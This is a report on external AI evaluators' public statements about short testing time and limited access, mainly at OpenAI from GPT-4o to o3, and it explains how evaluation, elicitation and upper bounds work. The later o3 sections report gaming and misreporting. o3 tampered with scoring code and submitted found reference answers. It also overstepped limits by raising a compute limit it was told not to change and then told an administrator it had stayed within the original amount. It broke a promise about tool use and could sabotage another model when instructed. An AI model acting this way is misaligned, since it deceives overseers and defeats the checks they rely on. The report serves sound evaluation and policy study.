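# AI evaluators' public statements about short testing time and limited access

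## Who tests AI models before release, and why time and access matter

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before the public can use it. AI companies run most of these tests themselves, looking for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Since about 2023, some companies have also let outside organisations, called external evaluators, test their models or review their safety claims. The external evaluators' findings usually appear in the system card, which a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Evaluators sometimes publish their own reports too.

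Since 2024, several external evaluators have said publicly that they had very little time, or too little access, to test AI models well. Over the same period, newspapers reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut its safety testing. How much these complaints matter depends on how evaluators use their time and what companies can withhold from them.

### The evaluating organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out work on a computer over many steps, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The evaluation work there grew into a unit called ARC Evals and then into METR, as Barnes told Daniel Filan (2024) on his podcast, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. METR's best-known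 measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Donations pay for most of METR's work. It takes no funding from AI companies, but they give it a large amount of free access to their models.

Apollo Research, a London organisation, tests mainly for deception, such as whether a model will hide its actions from the people who oversee it. When a model appears honest, Apollo also has to ask whether it detected that it was being tested. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo raised this concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

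The other two are government bodies. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Eastern Eye. Now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it tests for cyber-attack skills, chemical and biological misuse, and the abilities of autonomous agents. It also examines safeguards and effects on society. UK AISI puts its budget at £66m a year, which is far larger than a typical nonprofit's.

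Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with the UK institute. The tests covered three domains: biology, cyber, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). CAISI has since agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) dates the agreements to 5 May 2026. Under these agreements, companies may give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

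### From first access to release

METR published a dated account of its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The evaluation began on 4 November, when METR received an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November and learned on 11 November that OpenAI considered it final. The next day, METR was warned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected nearly all the results in its report after that warning. The evaluation nominally took two weeks, but METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on 14 November, two days after the warning.

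The tasks run mostly automatically. METR had the model attempt 170 of them, largely in software, cybersecurity and AI research. METR has an estimate of how long each task takes a human, mostly from contractors who did it. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which was about 2 hours 42 minutes for this model.

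That number means little until someone repairs the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work in many steps. METR (2024) published guidelines for doing this. The evaluator starts with practice tasks and sorts the failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works on every task: for example, the scaffold accidentally cuts off the task instructions, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are failures where a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks each step carefully may run out of budget before it finishes. The evaluator keeps making repairs and re-running the practice tasks until no spurious failures remain and it has worked on the five most important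 causes of failure. It then moves to the test tasks, where it continues to fix spurious failures but not real ones.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. The recommendations describe elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

Much of that work is reading transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run. In the November 2025 evaluation, METR used another model, GPT-5, to screen 385 runs for cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27, and staff who read those runs judged that in 14 of them the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting those 14 runs as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

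METR also asked OpenAI questions that no test could settle in the time available, such as whether the company knew of any technique that would drastically raise the model's performance. It took the answers on trust. METR then wrote its report, and OpenAI reviewed it under a review right, a contractual right to read the text before publication and, in this case, to approve it. Under such a right, a company can ask for redaction, the removal of confidential material. METR gives the report's publication date as 19 November in its list of evaluations.

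The testing window runs from the evaluator's first access to the date its results are due, and the company's release plans largely determine both dates. Any day lost to a bug or a late checkpoint leaves the evaluator less time to fix problems and review outputs.

### Why a short window pulls scores down

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model might do more with a better setup. Evaluators who are short on time can still run every task, since that is quick, but they cannot investigate every failure. Any failure they don't examine counts as a limit of the model, even if a broken tool caused it and fixing the tool would have raised the score.

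METR's November 2025 evaluation shows roughly how much faulty tasks can affect a result. Staff who read failed runs by an earlier checkpoint found seven faulty tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and some that assumed tools the model did not have. Removing them raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR noted that the check was one-sided because it looked only at failures, and that the correction was small compared with the measurement's uncertainty (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). The same correction raised the earlier GPT-5's time horizon by as much, so the comparison between the two models still held.

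People making safety decisions want an upper bound, a level of ability that the evaluator is confident the model does not exceed. This is much harder to get. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that the field had no good evidence of upper bounds, and described what would be reassuring. An evaluator would pick a skill the dangerous task clearly requires, such as recognising when a plan has failed, and train the model on many examples of it. If the model still could not learn the skill, that would be a reason to think it could not do the whole task. In most cases Barnes had seen, a model with enough examples did about as well as people. This kind of test requires permission to train the model as well as time.

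Some evidence suggests that hurried tests miss fairly little in practice. Before GPT-4 came out in 2023, Barnes's team forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than the team had. The public's gains were at the low end of the forecast. In 2025 METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that it probably did worse than METR's own. Haste can also make a score too high, because an evaluator with no time to read transcripts will count cheating as success.

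Short tests therefore usually underestimate what a model can do, by an amount nobody knows in advance. While models are far from dangerous, evaluators can allow for this with a large safety margin and still reach a reassuring conclusion, but that margin shrinks as models improve. Barnes said METR lacked the access needed to evaluate GPT-4 properly, but could still say something reasonable because the model's abilities were limited.

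### Four limits on what an evaluator can find and say

Complaints about "limited access" cover at least four different things, and a company can grant one while refusing another.

Short testing time is the most familiar limit on evaluators. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems using existing tools, but usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or re-run what failed. They cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

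Even with plenty of time, an evaluator may test a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the one the company releases. Its results then apply to a version nobody will use. More testing time can make this problem worse, because a company that grants access a month before launch may keep changing the model until then.

An evaluator may also lack access to a model's reasoning traces, which are the text it writes while working out an answer, or to the company's internal information, such as its own test results and how it trained the model. Without the traces, it is hard to tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, declining to do it, or holding back. In November 2025, METR read 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, though it called the sample very limited.

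The last limit, on freedom to publish, restricts what others learn about the measurement, not the measurement itself. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review in November 2025 would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. This limit can apply even when access is generous. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning traces, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the text (METR, 2026).

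Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for describing access, which they divide into access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from "black-box" (sending prompts and reading the outputs) through "grey-box" (seeing some of the internals, or being able to train the model further on the evaluator's own data) to "white-box" (seeing all of the internals). Information covers training data, the setup in which the model will run, the company's own evaluations, and safeguards. They use these categories to define three levels of access.

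| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a version without safety training, and reasoning traces | Basic, such as the system prompt and statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds further training on the evaluator's data and the probabilities behind each output | Adds descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
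| AL3 | Adds full view of the internals | Adds full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or cases where the release decision depends on the result |

Even the lowest level would give evaluators more time than they have usually had. At the highest level, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an external evaluator testing a closed model with white-box access, but they used only public information and may have missed private arrangements. Companies have since begun to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

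One kind of access can partly make up for another. For example, output probabilities let an evaluator reach a firm estimate from fewer runs, which saves days. But a large set of internal documents is of little use to an evaluator without time to read it. The three aspects don't include freedom to publish, so an evaluator could have everything in the AL3 row and still be unable to tell the public what it found.

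### Speaking up and keeping access

Almost all of this testing has depended on the company's consent. METR had "no mandate" for any kind of access, Barnes told Filan in 2024, and when it did get access, it worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to ask permission before publishing. It was not policing the companies. Two years later, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), access still came mostly through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

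Evaluators can test a model without the company's consent once it is released. Of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships and three had no company involvement, all on Chinese models by DeepSeek or Qwen. But companies control access to the model before release, to its raw reasoning, and to internal information, and they can decline to offer that access next time without giving a reason.

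An evaluator that gets five days for a job that needs twenty can say so publicly, which lets readers discount the result appropriately, but the company may then be less willing to invite it back. If the evaluator keeps quiet, it will probably get to test the next model, but its name adds credibility to a test it does not fully trust.

An evaluator might expect a company to punish criticism by not inviting it back, which would be hard to prove because nobody announces an invitation that was never sent. The company would lose a few paragraphs of a system card, while the evaluator would lose access to the models it exists to study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, shows how this dependence can affect an evaluator. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and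 that this had affected its choices. It let participants leave the exercise silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve that report.

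Alternatively, companies may need credible testers too much to punish them. Brundage and colleagues argue that customers, investors, insurers and governments have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". On that view, an outside test helps a company only if the tester is clearly free to complain, and cutting off a critic would undermine every favourable report the critic had written. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, who have a stake in the argument. But companies did seek outside tests from early on. Barnes recalled that OpenAI approached METR about GPT-4, and that companies tended to ask for evaluations when METR would rather have been researching how to do them.

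Evaluators who complained should have received fewer invitations or worse terms afterwards if the first expectation is right, and the same or better access if the second is. This test is weaker than it looks because evaluators choose their words with the next invitation in mind. A company has no need to punish a criticism that the evaluator has already softened or dropped, so a lack of retaliation would be little evidence of how the company would have reacted to a blunter statement.

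## OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 as the new model behind ChatGPT. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's safety tests into one week, citing three people familiar with the matter who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. They said some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush so that OpenAI could keep the launch date its leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

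The tests were part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It may release the model only if the score is medium or below with safeguards in place. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the procedure.

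OpenAI didn't dispute that testing took a week. A member of its preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

The disagreement was therefore about whether a week was enough, and OpenAI's side has some merit. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass. But this fallback would help only if someone studied the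 results before launch, and the team had warned the advisers who review the scores that they would have little time to do so.

The external evaluators METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in a forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*. METR ran the model on 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. It published its report on 7 August, nearly three months after the launch. The forum post described testing after release as better than nothing but much worse than testing beforehand.

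Other outsiders saw the model earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 external red teamers, who probed the model for harmful behaviour from early March to late June. Much of their work concerned the voice features, some of which OpenAI held back at launch. OpenAI ultimately rated GPT-4o low risk in three areas and borderline medium risk in persuasion.

One commenter on an AI safety forum thought the rush mattered less than it sounded, because a company that has tested a recent version thoroughly and left a large safety margin may not need to test the final version. The commenter objected that OpenAI's framework seemed to rely on testing the final model, but later acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Testing a model that is 90% trained could give evaluators more time, but another commenter replied that the last part of training might change a model significantly.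 METR soon had both too little time and an unfinished version to test, for two OpenAI models in a row.

### METR's test of o1-preview

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. OpenAI had trained both to write a long reasoning trace before answering. This time METR had access before the release. The system card by OpenAI (2024) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
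|---|---|
| 26 August | METR receives an early version of o1-preview |
| 28 August | METR receives o1-mini |
| 3 September | METR receives o1-preview |
| 9 September | METR's testing period ends |
| 12 September | OpenAI releases both models |

People who discussed the test at the time said METR had "about ten days". That is right if it counts working days, excluding the US Labor Day holiday, across all three versions. METR had o1-preview for only five working days. By comparison, external evaluators had no time with GPT-4o before its launch.

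METR gave the models multi-step tasks in a simulated computer environment. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already available to the public. It had trouble using its tools and responding when something went wrong. But it seemed better than the public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

METR therefore changed the scaffold to suit those strengths. In the new version, o1-preview advised other models, and the agent chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview matched the performance of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested, running on METR's ordinary scaffold. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they probably fixed a mismatch between o1-preview and the scaffold rather than just improving the scaffold for all models.

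METR also tested the model on seven difficult AI research tasks. The adapted agent made real progress on two of them and performed somewhat worse than the best public model, though slow connections to the model made that comparison imprecise.

METR concluded that the models did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated. But it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" because the models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores a lot, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures seemed to reflect a fundamental limit. METR expected that more computing time per answer, or a little extra training, would produce better results.

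OpenAI published METR's reservations in its own system card. It released the models three days after METR's testing period ended, having rated them low risk for autonomy based on its own tests. That rating may well have been right, but METR's results could not confirm it because they set no upper bound on the models' capabilities.

METR's later measurements suggest that its reservations were justified. In September 2024, METR had found o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly equal. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, now lists METR's time horizon as about 20 minutes for o1-preview and about 11 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The time horizon is a different measurement with wide error margins, so short testing time may not fully explain why the results differ. The best model on Epoch's list has a time horizon of more than 17 hours.

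### An earlier checkpoint of o1

OpenAI released the full o1 model in December 2024. It had invited METR back, so METR had not lost access over the September statement. However, METR received an earlier checkpoint rather than the released model. The two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, likewise said they tested "a version of" o1, and Apollo tested o1 for deception.

The blogger thezvi quoted METR's findings in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The checkpoint, with a scaffold tailored to it, performed about as well as people given two hours per attempt. It also solved a reasoning task on which METR had never seen a public model succeed. METR again declined to treat the result as a good upper bound on the model's capabilities. It estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools.

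Some of this came from missing information about o1's training. METR did not know the particular formats in which OpenAI had trained o1 to call tools, or other details that would have helped it understand what the model was good at. An evaluator can work out a tool format by trial and error, but that takes days that a short message from the company would have saved.

OpenAI's own risk tests had the same checkpoint problem. Readers noticed that o1 scored worse than o1-preview on some of them, which was odd for a better model. Roon, who posts about OpenAI's work as an employee, said the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon called the released o1 better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way" and was not sure why OpenAI had failed to communicate this. On 11 December, thezvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model,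 but had received no substantive answer two days later.

thezvi assumed that METR, at least, had tested the final o1, because its results looked so much stronger. A METR researcher corrected this online and pointed out that the system card did mention the earlier checkpoint. If someone writing a long commentary on the card could miss that, many other readers probably did too.

OpenAI's own figures for o1-preview suggest that a late change of checkpoint can make a big difference. The company tested a near-final version and the final version on hacking competition challenges, giving each model 12 attempts at every challenge. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.0% on high-school challenges and from 2.5% to 7.3% on professional ones. Neither version solved any of the university-level challenges, and OpenAI still judged the model to be below its medium threshold.

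### How much the fixable failures could hide

Readers can use METR's 70% figure, from its December test of o1, to estimate how far its o1 score might have been too low. For o1-preview, METR reported only a high rate of potentially fixable failures.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. If 70% of the 70 failures are spurious, then 49 attempts failed because of the setup and 21 failed because the task was too hard. Fixing the setup could raise the score from 30% to at most 79%. For any success rate *s*, the highest possible corrected score is *s* + 0.7(1 − *s*).

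This sum counts every attempt spoiled by the setup as a success, which is too generous, since a model can get past a broken tool and then fail at the hard part of the task. A more careful guess is that the spoiled attempts would have succeeded at the same rate as the unspoiled ones, 30 of 51, or 59%. If so, fixing everything would raise the overall score to 59%.

An evaluator may also be unable to fix every problem. The METR researcher who corrected thezvi warned that METR used the word "spurious" broadly. With earlier models, about half of the problems in this category could be fixed with a little effort. If METR repaired only half of the 49 spoiled attempts, and 59% of those then succeeded, the score would be about 44%.

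| Measured success rate | Half the faults fixed, repaired attempts succeed as often as clean ones | All faults fixed, repaired attempts succeed as often as clean ones | All faults fixed, every repaired attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 73% |
| 30% | 44% | 59% | 79% |
| 50% | 63% | 77% | 85% |

The true score is less certain when the measured score is lower. A model measured at 10% might have a true score of 19% or 73%, depending on assumptions that the evaluator had no time to check. Even the middle column may be too high, because tools are more likely to break during long tasks, which are also harder to finish. The percentages don't convert directly into hours of human work, since that would depend on which failed tasks the repairs turned into successes.

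To narrow the range, an evaluator would have to fix the faults and run the tasks again.

### Should ten days have been enough?

When the o1-preview system card came out, a forum commenter asked why an evaluation should take more than ten days, and whether METR, which already had its tasks and software, just needed to plug in the model and run the tests.

Others answered that METR also had to work around failures caused by the setup, and that ten days had not been enough to do this for o1-preview. One of them added that evaluations are meant to give warning when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, but the warning may come after the release if evaluators need weeks to learn how to test a new kind of model. Another commenter wanted the law to require enough time for testing, with the results going to officials who could stop a release.

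METR's results are evidence against the "press go" view. If METR had only run o1-preview in its basic scaffold, it would have reported that the model was weaker than those already on the market. The METR researcher later recalled that only a few days of human work had raised the model's scores substantially. Given that gain, a few more days would probably have raised them further.

More days of testing would not have solved everything. The METR researcher explained in December that there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. To argue that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to claim to have tried as hard as anyone will after the release. This is almost never true, because a model has far more users than testers. Outside developers later used new scaffolds to improve o1-preview's coding substantially, although the researcher had seen no groundbreaking gains from scaffolds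 in general.

The researcher suggested giving evaluators an advantage over the public, such as a model that doesn't refuse requests or permission to train it a little further. If an evaluator with that advantage still fails to get a dangerous result, the failure is much more reassuring. OpenAI had done something like this in its own biology tests, where experts used versions that would not refuse. But companies rarely give substantial advantages to people testing models before release, for practical and economic reasons.

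In ten days, METR was able to show some of what o1-preview could do, and with more time it would probably have found greater capabilities. To establish an upper bound, METR would also have needed a different kind of access. OpenAI accepted part of this argument. In the o1 card, as thezvi quoted it, the company wrote that its own tests should be seen as "a lower bound for potential risks", and gave this as a reason to keep monitoring how people used its models after release.

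### METR's follow-up in January 2025

On 31 January 2025, according to its *Evaluation reports*, METR published a follow-up on the limits of its evaluations of o1 and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fuller account could help people interpret the scores, but the public had been using o1 since December, so it came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

By then METR was also questioning how much weight to put on tests just before release. Two weeks earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued that such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can do harm inside the company, and testing it only in the last two weeks before launch would be too late to prevent that. Someone might steal the model, an employee might misuse it, or it might sabotage research while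 working as an agent.

METR recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before staff begin using a model widely. It also wanted them to forecast their next models' abilities and to disclose dangerous abilities even in models they had not released. It still thought companies should test before release, which it called probably necessary but not sufficient.

Earlier testing would give evaluators more time to learn how to work with a model before its launch. But they would be testing an earlier checkpoint, which had made the o1 results hard to interpret. Evaluators could deal with that by doing the slow work on an early version and re-running the tasks on the final one, if the company gave them a few days with it.

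## OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025

OpenAI gave the public little notice of its next two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On 4 April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "change of plans" and said OpenAI would release the models after all, "probably in a couple of weeks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Financial Times then reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI released the models twelve days after Altman's announcement.

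The newspaper's story of 11 April cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and fewer resources to deal with any dangers. They blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with the six months of testing for GPT-4, launched in March 2023.

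Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person who knew how OpenAI was developing and testing o3. They said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the new pace "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". If o3 came out the following week, as expected, testers would have less than a week with it.

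On 15 April OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The next day it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it had assessed under the new version. METR noted in its report on the two models that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds.

TechCrunch, a technology news site, connected METR's remark with the Financial Times story. METR, which OpenAI had invited to test its models, now seemed to be confirming under its own name what the anonymous testers had said. On 27 April, TechCrunch corrected its article to say that METR had not meant that it had less time to test o3 than o1.

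### METR's 15 days

OpenAI (2025) wrote in its system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days". The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* says it lasted three weeks. The two figures match if OpenAI was counting working days, but the company did not say whether it was.

The correction fits either reading. METR's test of o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024 lasted 15 calendar days, or ten working days, so METR had at least as long for o3 and perhaps 50% longer. The o3 testing also started before Altman's announcement, since 15 days of testing before a release on 16 April must have begun by 2 April.

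After the correction, METR's remark was still evidence that evaluators had too little time, but it no longer showed that they were getting less time than before. That claim now depended on the Financial Times's anonymous sources and their comparison with GPT-4.

Fifteen days was less than the 20 business days in the EU's later code of practice. Charnock and colleagues would allow even more time for a "step change" in ability, the phrase OpenAI used for the two models in its launch announcement. Companies often use such phrases at launches, but METR's results also showed a large advance.

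### Was GPT-4 typical?

The six months for GPT-4 covered more than testing. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. In that time, OpenAI also consulted more than 50 outside experts about possible dangers and trained the model further to make it behave more safely. Comparing the six months with one evaluator's testing window therefore exaggerates the difference, because the six months covered a whole safety programme. Windows Central says testers had "up to" six months, so some may have had less.

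OpenAI also said it spent six months on safety work partly because it was worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that launching a powerful model would push rivals to hurry. Two years later, the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI was hurrying because of its rivals.

The known figures for OpenAI's models measure different things:

| Model | Release | Time before release | What the time covers |
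|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | OpenAI's safety work, including outside experts and changes to the model |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | None | METR's evaluation |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 15 calendar days | METR's evaluation, across three versions of the models |
| o3 | April 2025 | "Just days" | Tests by staff and outside groups, according to the Financial Times's sources |
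| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days, calendar or working | METR's evaluation |

If OpenAI's own testing time fell sharply, it had done so by May 2024, almost a year before the Financial Times story. Later figures are too vague to show whether it fell further. METR had no testing time before GPT-4o's release, about two weeks before o1-preview's, and no less before o3's. So testing was much shorter in 2025 than in 2023, but there is little evidence that it was still getting shorter.

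The testing of GPT-4 provides one good argument for longer tests. A person familiar with that work told the Financial Times that testers had found dangerous capabilities two months in, long after a 15-day test would have ended. But testers in 2022 were still inventing their methods, while by 2025 METR and OpenAI had large collections of ready-made tasks. Something that took two months to find in GPT-4 might take a few days in a similar model. However, o3 could use many more tools while it reasoned, and METR had learned from testing o1-preview that evaluators may have to adapt their methods to a new kind of model.

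### What METR and Apollo found

METR estimated a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. This is often called reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the way the test is marked. In one task, o3 had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by replacing the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. The Decoder describes another case in which o3 found the reference answer in the program's memory and submitted it as its own. METR gave successful cheats a score of zero.

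About two weeks of testing was evidently enough to find cheating, but METR could measure its rate only roughly. With 5 cases in 24 runs, the true rate on the chip task could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 40%. METR could narrow that range by running the task more times, which mostly takes computing power, but finding kinds of cheating that nobody has thought to look for takes people and time.

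Apollo tested whether the models would deceive the people they worked for. It gave them a goal, strongly nudged them to pursue it, and watched what they did when a rule got in the way. Both models schemed less than o1 in these tests but still deceived people. In one scenario, the model had 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and an instruction not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told a system administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used it anyway.

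Apollo also tested whether o3 could sabotage another AI model when instructed to, and it could, for example by inserting hidden weaknesses. The Decoder's headline called o3 probably OpenAI's riskiest model to date, but METR did not think its results showed a significant catastrophic risk, and Apollo considered catastrophic harm from scheming unlikely. Apollo did expect smaller harms, such as a model misleading a user about a mistake and leaving faulty code in place.

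A third evaluator, the security company Pattern Labs, gave o3 a series of hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

METR and Apollo both indicated that they might learn more from the model's internal reasoning. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but the outputs would not necessarily reveal such behaviour. Apollo suggested examining reasoning traces to learn more about the risk of everyday deception. More testing time with the same access would not have resolved these doubts.

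### OpenAI's answers on speed and thoroughness

OpenAI defended its pace mainly by pointing to automation. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

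This argument has some merit. In the year before o3, OpenAI had published safety findings for six models and products, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. It could hardly have spent six months testing each in turn, and some may have changed too little to need that long. Automated tests also let a company track a model throughout its training, a practice METR itself had recommended in January.

Someone still has to work out whether an automated test's score is meaningful. In the fuller web version of the o3 system card, for example, OpenAI warned that the new models, which could browse the internet, might look up answers to questions meant to test their reasoning. For its hacking challenges, it therefore reported only results from runs without browsing.

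In *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*, thezvi argued that a model can't be tested properly in days, because people need time to think, probe and build tools. He conceded that OpenAI's early record on release decisions had been excellent, but objected that the newer procedures might miss the most important problems.

The Financial Times's sources had two complaints besides the short testing time, and OpenAI's published documents give some support to both. One was about the use of checkpoints. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a version that OpenAI would keep changing, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The o3 card confirms that OpenAI ran tests during training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it planned to launch. External evaluators received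 both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but the card describes METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints.

"Nearly identical" may have been true of o3, but the final o1-preview had done much better on hacking challenges than a near-final version.

The other complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen material. An evaluator might fine-tune a model on biology data, for example, to find out how much help a determined person could get from it. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind but, according to the Financial Times's sources, had done them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, released earlier in 2025, included such a result only for GPT-4o.

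OpenAI replied that there was no agreed requirement to fine-tune models for testing, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods. This didn't answer the charge of breaking its own commitment. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, four days after the newspaper's story, the new framework dropped OpenAI's own requirement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document.

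OpenAI did some extra training for its o3 tests. It gives the example of a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Testing such a model reveals o3's existing knowledge, whereas fine-tuning on biology data might show what it could quickly learn.

In the same week, OpenAI released another model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using the definition of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

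OpenAI's own results suggest that a hurried test was riskier for o3 than for earlier models. The company judged that neither model reached its "high" threshold in biology and chemistry, cyber-attacks or AI self-improvement. But it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to cross that threshold soon. Given 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI had reported 7.3% for o1-preview seven months earlier, although the set of challenges may have changed.

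### Anonymous complaints and a signed one

The anonymous testers and METR both described haste at OpenAI in the spring of 2025. The testers gave a motive, accused the company of neglecting public safety, and predicted disaster. METR, by contrast, described its test conditions in a note on methods, without blaming anyone.

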